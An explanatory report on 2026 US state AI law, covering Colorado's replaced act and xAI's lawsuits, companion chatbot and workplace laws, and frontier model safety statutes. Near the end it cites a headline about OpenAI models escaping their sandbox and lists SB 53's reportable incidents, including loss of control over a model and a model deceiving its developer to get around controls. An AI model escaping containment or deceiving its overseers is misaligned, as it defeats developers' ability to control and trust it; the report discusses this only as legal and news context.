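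McCay, who had welcomed the bill's defeat, faced Fiefia in a Republican primary on June 23. Fiefia won with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He won the nomination despite defying the White House, but voters had other issues to consider, so the result is weak evidence of how they viewed HB 286. In 2027 he joins the Senate, where his chatbot bill fell three votes short.

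## Colorado's law in court and its replacement

The White House had opposed bills in Utah and Florida, but Colorado had already enacted the law that Trump's order criticizes by name. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature replaced that law with a much narrower one. At the time, xAI was suing to stop the original act, with the Justice Department on its side. But Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the act since its first weeks, long before Trump signed the order, so the replacement may not be the order's first success.

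### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made consequential decisions about people or were a substantial factor in them. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether, or on what terms, someone got a job, schooling, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or government services.

Developers and "deployers", the businesses that use the software, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors someone because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without intending to discriminate. Unequal results alone were not enough, because a court would also have asked whether the company had taken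 sensible precautions, as in an ordinary negligence case.

The act listed many of those precautions. A developer had to tell its business customers and the public how it evaluated and limited the risk of discrimination. It also had to tell the attorney general if its system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to. A deployer needed a risk-management policy and impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and risks. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The penalty was up to $20,000 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counted each person the system screened as a separate violation.

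Governor Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, with "reservations" about its effect on the technology industry. Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027, and in August Weiser called the act "really problematic". Polis then called a special session, but legislators only delayed the act to June 30, 2026. This history comes from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), and xAI had an interest in including it because it helps to show that the officials defending the act had never much liked it.

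### xAI's free speech claims

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Colorado on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims and put the First Amendment first.

xAI argues that building an AI model is a form of expression. Developers choose the training data, approve sample answers, reward some kinds of response over others and give the model standing instructions. xAI gives the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. If a model's answers reflect its developer's choices, xAI argues, a state that makes the developer change them is compelling speech.

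xAI adds that Colorado favored one viewpoint, because the act exempted some efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". On this account the company would have had to build the state's opinions about race into Grok. It also objects to publishing statements about the risk of discrimination that it would not otherwise make.

xAI's claim is strongest for a chatbot's answers to the public. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which xAI quotes, the Supreme Court warned against letting the government change private speech to suit its own idea of a healthy debate. But Colorado's act applied to Grok only when someone used it for decisions such as hiring or lending, and xAI itself says personnel departments can use Grok to screen résumés. A score that leads an employer to reject an applicant is part of a hiring decision, which states have regulated for decades. xAI could reply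 that it trains one model for many uses, so adjusting it for résumé screening might also change Grok's answers to the public.

xAI's theory fits poorly with the administration's. xAI says that building a model involves "important value judgments at every stage". The order, like the FTC's later draft statement on Colorado, assumes that a model's outputs are truthful until a state law makes the company alter them.

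xAI also claims that the act is unconstitutionally vague, because it left "historical discrimination" undefined, and that it unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce. The act protected Colorado residents wherever the software ran, and xAI has no office in the state. After *Ross*, a law's reach across state borders does not by itself make it invalid.

### The equal protection argument

The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24. Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. He relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department therefore did not need Trump's order to join the suit. Its use of the 1964 act probably explains why it took up only the equal protection claim and left the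 speech and commerce claims to xAI.

In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did.

Courts allow a government to treat people differently by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means, a test that governments usually fail. Colorado's act did not sort anyone by race, so the department had to argue that the act made companies do so. Any system that scores large numbers of people will produce some differences between groups, and the act required companies to look for these differences and act on them before any court had found them unlawful. A company afraid of penalties would therefore adjust its system until the groups had equal results. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the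 standard for compliance". Colorado would then be causing racial treatment that it could not impose directly. The department also challenged the exemption for diversity, which in its view let companies discriminate in the direction the state preferred.

Colorado's best answer relies on the word "unlawful" in the act's definition, because existing civil rights law determines which differences are unlawful. Federal employment law, for example, has long prohibited hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without a good business reason, even when the employer meant no harm. If pressure to avoid such results violates the Constitution, then so does an important part of federal law, and the Supreme Court has never held that. Companies can also often reduce a disparity without looking at anyone's race. If résumé software marks down applicants who live far from the office, for example,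 and distance doesn't predict how well people work, the company can remove distance from everyone's score.

The department could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) in reply. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it takes such a step. The Court decided the case under the civil rights statute and left the constitutional question open. A company worried about liability under Colorado's act might well have adjusted its scores on weaker evidence. But the act required only reasonable care, and it is hard to see how breaking federal law could count as reasonable care.

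The exemption was harder to defend, because a state that writes a preference for diversity into an antidiscrimination law invites strict review, and xAI points out that the legislature made no findings to justify doing so. But xAI's quotation leaves out the start of the clause, which covered only systems used to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. Recruiting more widely is different from favoring someone in the final decision. The exemption also did not legalize discrimination, because other civil rights laws still applied. A judge who found the clause unconstitutional might have removed it and left the duty of care in place.

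### What stopped enforcement

No judge has ruled on any of this. On the day the Justice Department joined, the parties asked the court to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung did so on April 27. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives his terms:

- Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues. This covers the 2024 act and any replacement enacted in the 2026 session.
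- xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules under whichever law applies.
- All other deadlines wait for the ruling.

Judge Chung signed an order pausing enforcement of Colorado's law. Weiser has to obey it, but he and his opponents had asked for it together. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law, which is more accurate than accounts that say the court blocked it. Both sides cited the likelihood that legislators would soon amend or replace the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Chung reasoned that a pause would save everyone money and would not harm anybody outside the case. He did not find that xAI was likely to win.

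Jenner & Block also describes the promise as covering enforcement against xAI. The order is not limited to xAI, so as written it protects every company.

The case has hardly moved since: by mid-November the only new entry on the docket was a lawyer's withdrawal in October, and Colorado had not filed an answer to the claims. The next step depends on the rules. Weiser's office published a draft on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and it has to adopt final rules by January 1, 2027. If it adopted them on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to file its request, and the judge might then take months to rule. The new law can still take effect on time, but under the April order the state could not punish violations from the law's first weeks or months.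 That effect is narrower than the one described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), which warned that the suit could delay the law itself.

### The 2026 replacement

Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, introduced its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

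The new law imposes no general duty to prevent discrimination and requires no impact assessments. It applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, so clerical uses do not count. The law covers nearly the same decisions as the old law, but not legal services. Small businesses and nonprofits must also comply.

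Developers must give their customers documentation on the system's intended uses, the kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations and how a person should review its results. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. The attorney general is still the only enforcer, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. A company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly does not get this chance, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq.

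The new act still addresses discrimination. When someone sues under existing civil rights law over an automated decision, the act determines how the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology. Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to check their contracts for such terms at once.

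Businesses and the state are now arguing over the rules. The August draft set detailed standards for when a system materially influences a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review, and it extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog. In a letter, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that even the revised October draft went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve more months to comply. Weiser's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that this statement is not binding, and he has a point, since a later attorney general could ignore it.

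### A rejected job applicant under each law

Suppose a 58-year-old nurse applies for a job at a Denver hospital that uses software to rank applicants. The software wrongly lists her license as lapsed. It also gives lower scores to people who finished their training long ago, which counts against older applicants. The hospital relies on the ranking and rejects her.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
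| Before the hospital uses the software | The hospital adopts a risk policy and assesses the risk of discrimination | The developer gives the hospital technical documentation |
| When she applies | The hospital tells her about the software | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After the rejection | She learns the main reasons, and can correct her data and appeal to a person | Within 30 days she gets a plain-language account of the software's role and of her rights to correct data and ask for human review |
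| If the software disadvantages older people | The attorney general can act if the hospital or developer failed to take reasonable care | She has to rely on existing age discrimination law |

The two laws would help her about equally with the mistake about her license. Under either one, she could have the record corrected and ask for a person to look at her application again. The 2024 act required human review only where technically feasible, and the 2026 act requires it only where commercially reasonable. A hospital might refuse the review if it had five thousand applicants, but it would have little reason to if it had only five.

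The new law gives her less protection than the 2024 act against the software's lower scores for older applicants. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the new right of correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so she cannot use it to challenge the ranking itself. The 2024 act would have required the hospital to look for this problem before she applied, and the attorney general could have acted on behalf of everyone it affected. Under the new law she has to suspect the problem herself. The hospital will describe in its letter the part the software played in her rejection, but it need not show how other people her age did. If she sues, the three years of records may help her lawyer find out.

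The new law is easier for the hospital to follow because it can check whether it sent a letter within 30 days. Under the old law, it could never be quite sure that its care had been reasonable.

### Why Colorado retreated

Polis had doubts about the act from the day he signed it, eighteen months before Trump's order, and the new starting date is the one he asked for in May 2025. Trump can't have caused any of that. But Polis's doubts had not been enough to get the act amended. The legislature failed to amend it in its 2025 session and again in August, when he had called it back partly for that purpose.

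Business pressure is hard to separate from Polis's own doubts because he had adopted many of the industry's arguments. In his signing statement, he worried about innovation and a "patchwork" of state rules. A state AI policy work group seems to have broken the deadlock with its plan for a replacement, which was public before xAI sued. According to a law firm's description on Mondaq, the plan already included the new law's name for the technology, its three-year rule on records and its approach to notices after an adverse decision. Rodriguez, the sponsor, had accepted the plan's main points by March. He told Axios Denver, in a remark reprinted by the Rocky Mountain Voice, that the group had "kept the framework" of his policy. After he agreed, the governor and the industry faced little remaining opposition in the legislature.

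The lawsuit came too late to explain the substance of the replacement, though it may have helped with the timing. xAI noted in its April 9 complaint that nobody had yet introduced a bill, and Rodriguez introduced his three weeks later. The pending constitutional case may also have persuaded some hesitant legislators. But the session was about to end and the act was due to take effect on June 30, so legislators had to decide in May anyway. The case also reduced the pressure on them in one respect, because after April 27 the state could not have enforced the old act on time.

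Broader federal pressure is harder to rule out. Holland & Knight writes that the replacement followed months of legal and political pressure, and the order had put Colorado's broadband money at risk since December, before the work group published its plan. Still, the governor's doubts and business objections probably explain most of the retreat, and the suit explains at most how quickly it happened.

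Other states had already turned away from Colorado's original approach. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, and Texas chose to punish only intentional discrimination. California's new rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, concentrate on procedure. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that make decisions without real human involvement. Unlike Colorado, California generally lets people opt out of the automated process, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

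### xAI's case against California

California did not agree to a pause when xAI sued it, so that case gives a better idea of how such challenges fare. The law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts twelve categories of information that the summary must include for any system released since January 2022. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and claimed that it compelled speech.

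In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against the law. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company had not shown that the summary would reveal any actual trade secret. The ruling left the law's validity undecided. Bernal found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success.

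xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, has sided with California. It argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products, as long as the burden is not undue. xAI could answer that a list of data sources is more revealing than a warning label. It would need to give specifics, though, and Bernal found those missing.

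xAI said that Colorado's 2024 act would force it to change what its model produces, which is a more serious interference with speech than California's requirement that it describe the model. Colorado's replacement law removed most of the basis for that complaint. The new law mostly requires documentation, notices and explanations, so if xAI goes ahead with its request for an injunction, it will probably have to argue much as it did in California. The Justice Department would also need a new legal theory, because the replacement dropped the duty of care the department attacked. Colorado is in a different federal circuit, so the judge there could consider a Ninth Circuit ruling but would not have to follow it.

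xAI has also lost in Minnesota, where it sued on July 27, 2026, over the state's ban on AI "nudification" technology. The court refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed that decision as well. Of its three suits, only the one in Colorado has stopped a state from enforcing an AI law, and there the state consented.

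## Chatbot, insurance, workplace and data center laws of 2026

While Colorado was replacing its general law on automated decisions, most other states that passed AI laws in 2026 chose narrower subjects, such as chatbots that children treat as friends or software that denies insurance claims. Chatbots drew the most bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products by July 1.

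### The laws that other states copied

California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company advertises it, so it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

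Under SB 243 a company must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must publish and follow a protocol to keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

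New York requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours for users of all ages, but has no special rules for minors. California's rules for minors apply only when the company "knows" a user's age. This leaves a large gap, because 14-year-olds who enter a false birth date are not covered.

### Fourteen laws in states of both parties

Six of the 14 laws came from states where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, and eight from states where Republicans do. Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island also passed them in the first half of the year, and Hawaii's was in force by September. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a bill in June, according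 to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Brennen counted 14 states rather than these ten because he included "similar laws". One of those is probably a Tennessee law that, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. At least eight other state laws, including one in Rhode Island, deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care.

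*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the ten new laws with the two from 2025. All twelve require a company to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most of the newer laws also regulate how a chatbot behaves toward minors. Many forbid it to offer points and rewards to keep the conversation going, for example, or to discourage a child from seeking an adult's help. Colorado also prohibits chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

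Chatbot laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while those in most other states cover only bots that can also sustain a relationship. Unless an exemption applies, a homework helper that remembers nothing between sessions could be covered by the first group of laws but not the second.

### Age checks and parental control

Brennen found the clearest partisan difference in how bills handle a user's age. Republican-backed bills more often required strong age verification and parental oversight. Florida's failed bill, for example, would have required a parent's consent. Supporters of age checks can point to the gap in SB 243, whose rules for minors protect only those a company can identify. But to identify minors, a company has to check adults too, and a reliable check may require an identity document or a face scan. Users would be giving these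 to a business that also stores their personal conversations.

CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540. It cited a French regulator's paper on age checks and privacy, and federal cases about Arkansas and Texas laws on children's internet use. CCIA also objected that the bill's definition was subjective and could cover businesses that do not sell AI companions.

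Governor Brian Kemp signed SB 540 in May, according to the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). The Georgia law requires an age check only before a user reaches features that might produce sexually explicit content. That is probably the easiest kind of age check to defend in court, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornographic websites in 2025.

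The partisan split is clearer in the bills than in the enacted laws. Most of the laws, in states of both parties, protect minors when the company knows or has reason to know the user's age, and do not require companies to check ages. In the first half of 2026, Colorado, where Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers, adopted the broadest duty to estimate users' ages. By September, California, another Democratic state, had adopted some of the country's strictest parental controls.

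### Adam's Law in California

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill for minors, because he thought it could in effect ban them from using the technology. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, he promised to work on another bill the next year. He signed that bill on September 10, 2026, as one of 13 child safety bills. Another of the 13 requires social media companies to either stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

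The chatbot act, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose death also prompted Fiefia's bill in Utah. Its text (CalMatters, 2026) requires companies either to determine each user's age, mainly from an age signal sent by the user's device or app store, or to treat every user as a child.

A child's account starts with four restrictions that only a parent can change:

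- a limit of one hour per session
- a limit of two hours per day
- no push notifications
- no use of past conversations to shape new ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and reduce them. Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, starting by 2029 for existing products. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

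OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). One reason may be that legislators had softened it. Earlier versions would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. They would also have required every audit report to go to the attorney general, who now receives a summary and must have cause to ask for the rest. Prosecutors can still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages.

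When a child is in imminent danger, the act says a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher reported, which was that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

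The act also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, and California laws signed in September normally take effect on January 1, but most of the new protections start on July 1, 2027. In between, companies would still need a crisis protocol, but they would no longer have to give the three-hour reminders or follow the specific limits on sexual content.

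### One chatbot in three states

Suppose a company with $40 million in yearly revenue sells only a phone app with a companion chatbot for users of all ages. On July 1, 2027, it has to follow Adam's Law and what remains of SB 243 in California, SB 540 in Georgia, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| | California | Connecticut | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
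| Reminders that it is AI | Periodic, for children | Hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, or a notice that stays on screen | At the start of each session, then hourly for minors and every three hours for adults |
| Users' ages | Determine them or treat everyone as a child | No check required, but the rules for minors apply if the company has reason to believe a user is one | Check before offering features that might produce sexually explicit content |
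| Minors' screen time | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it | Tools for minors and parents to manage it | Tools for minors or parents to manage it |
| Crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | Also imminent physical violence | Severe harm and related emotional crises |
| Paperwork | Risk assessment, published policies, yearly report to the state | Published protocol | Published summary and yearly number of crisis referrals |

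The company can meet the notice rules in all three states by showing every user a notice at the start of each session and once an hour after that. This would comply with Georgia's law under either published reading of it. MultiState lists the law as requiring a reminder only every three hours, even for minors, while PolicyRisk, a legislative tracking service, and Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) both list an hourly reminder for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum expects in *SB 5 in Five* that companies may adopt the hourly notice for everyone.

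The same approach works for crises. The company can write one protocol covering suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and refer users to the 988 crisis line everywhere. It can also apply the strictest content rules to every minor. Connecticut, for instance, requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a companion from simulating loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end a conversation. This final text is milder than the description by Tobey and colleagues, who say the law forbids any companion for minors that could foreseeably behave in such ways.

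Age is harder to handle with one design. The company could lawfully avoid checking ages in all three states by treating every user as a child and removing all sexual content. But in California the time limits would then also apply to adults, unless the company actually knew they were adults, so a paying adult could be limited to two hours a day. Most companies with many adult customers will therefore want to determine ages in California. It's unclear whether Georgia would accept California's age signal as a "commercially reasonable" check for sexual features, so a company that offers them might need a second check there.

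A therapy feature that is legal for minors in Connecticut could be illegal for them in California. Connecticut lets a companion chatbot offer mental health services to minors if the developer designed it for that purpose, followed clinical best practices and met several other conditions. California lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child only if the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device.

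The state laws come closest to contradicting each other on who controls a minor's settings. Connecticut requires tools that let both minors and parents manage screen time, while California lets only parents change the default limits. A company could probably comply with both by letting minors set shorter limits and only parents set longer ones, though a very literal reading of California's act would forbid minors from changing the limits at all.

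The company could not avoid state-specific paperwork by redesigning its product. California requires a yearly report to its Office of Suicide Prevention, while Georgia requires the number of crisis referrals to be made public, according to BillTrack50, another tracking service. Because these laws differ, the company has to do more legal work and perhaps give up some product features. But obeying one state's law does not force it to break another's, which is the conflict the Justice Department would most like to show in a commerce clause case.

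### Firing, hiring and monitoring workers

Newsom had also vetoed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025. That bill covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and firing. According to HR Dive, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026.

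California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must confirm the decision with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employer must also give the employee a written notice that describes the data the system used and names a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The bill also lets workers ask to see the data, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

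Much will depend on the word "primarily", because a worker gets the notice only if the employer concedes that the system was the main basis for the decision. A manager who fires a warehouse worker after receiving a score of 31 out of 100 for her can say that the score was only one consideration, and she might never learn otherwise.

Other laws in the package bar employers from using AI to predict workers' emotions and from collecting data on their brain or nerve signals. They also require companies to tell workers when AI causes layoffs. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, said that because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

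Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had asked for. Newsom signed limits on AI in patient care but vetoed two bills meant to protect health care workers. Johnson reports that labor leaders had said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. As a Democrat with presidential ambitions, Newsom probably cared much more about the unions' wishes than the White House's.

Connecticut's act requires employers to tell workers and applicants in writing, before making a decision about them, that software will be a substantial factor in it. The notice must give the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it uses, where the data came from and how the tool will assess the worker or applicant. The requirement applies to tools put into use from October 1, 2027. Scheduling and productivity monitoring are exempt.

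Colorado's new law requires an explanation after a rejection and lets people ask for a human review. Connecticut's notice rules do neither, so an applicant would know that software had ranked her but not why she was rejected. Connecticut also changed its employment discrimination law so that an employer accused of discrimination can't use the software as a defense, but a court may consider how well the employer tested it for bias. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring it, a lighter approach than Colorado's abandoned duty of care.

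### Insurance, prices and labels

States enacted at least six laws in the first half of 2026 that limit how health insurers use AI, in both Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington. Georgia's SB 444, for example, bars insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI output, without review by a qualified person, according to Ungovr, a website that tracks AI law. A reviewer who approves hundreds of denials a day could satisfy such a rule while adding little scrutiny.

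State insurance rules are relatively safe from legal challenge. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states, which makes a dormant commerce clause challenge very hard to win. But many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, generally keeps state insurance law from applying to those plans.

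Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska passed laws on dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts prices based on demand or data about the customer. These laws go further than New York's existing disclosure rule if they restrict the practice itself.

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has also required anyone selling an AI subscription there to explain the limits on its use in advance and to tell customers whether the company can later reduce the quality of the service.

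The same act requires developers to mark AI-made images, audio and video so that they can be detected as synthetic. It exempts text-only content and tools that merely assist with editing, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. Utah's deepfake law requires large platforms to keep data about a file's origin. The two rules complement each other, because a label is of little use if a platform removes it when someone uploads the file. Neither does much about fakes made with software from a developer that ignores the law.

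### Data centers

For about fifteen years, state laws on data centers mostly gave them tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 28 data center laws, and Brennen found that many gave the state more control over how companies build and run the facilities. Both parties took part in this change. Alabama's utility regulator will review contracts with very large electricity users, and Idaho limited where data centers can buy water for cooling. Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment, and Maine excluded data centers from a tax break for business equipment.

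Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 requires electric companies to create special rates so that large customers pay the costs "fairly allocated to them", including those left over if they leave or use much less power than planned. For example, a utility might build a substation and power lines for a data center, expecting to recover the cost over thirty years. If the data center closed after six, the utility would normally try to recover the rest from its other customers, including households.

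This should work well for equipment that serves a single data center. It will be harder to apply to a new power plant that supplies the whole region, because regulators have to decide how much of its cost the data center caused.

The Maine and New York legislatures went further and passed moratoriums on data center development. Maine's governor vetoed the bill there. New York's was awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul in early July, and New York governors often act on regular-session bills as late as December. Dozens of cities have also imposed temporary pauses.

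### Enforcement so far

Most of the chatbot and workplace laws have not started, so there has been little for states to enforce:

| Start | Laws |
|---|---|
| In force by December 2026 | Companion laws in California (SB 243), Hawaii and New York; Connecticut's subscription rules |
| January 1, 2027 | Companion laws in Connecticut, Oregon and Washington |
| July 1, 2027 | Companion laws in Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska; most of Adam's Law |
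| October 1, 2027 | Connecticut's rules on notice to workers and applicants |

The companion laws in Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island also take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues report that attorneys general and private plaintiffs keep filing cases over chatbots that allegedly led to self-harm, violence or emotional dependence. They can sue without a companion law. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 over her son's death, before any state had such a law, and attorneys general can use general consumer protection statutes.

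The new laws should make some of these cases easier to prove. A state would only have to show, for example, that a company had no crisis protocol, not that the lack of one caused a death. Vaguer duties, such as taking "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence, will be harder to enforce. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August that list what he would consider, including how well a company tests and monitors its safeguards and whether it fixes the problems it finds. Since no other state with a companion law has comparable guidance, Tobey and colleagues think courts and regulators elsewhere may look to Colorado's.

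## Safety laws for the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois

Both Republican and Democratic states regulate chatbots, but only three states, all Democratic, have passed general safety laws for frontier models. California's governor signed its law in September 2025. New York's governor followed that December, eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois's in July 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so a company that understands one of the laws will mostly understand the others.

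### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom had objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then convened experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's report recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks what they say.

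SB 53 still covers only the largest models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers have a few duties, such as reporting incidents, but the state can fine only large ones.

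A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does next, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The act sets no standard for any of these practices. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

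Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behavior

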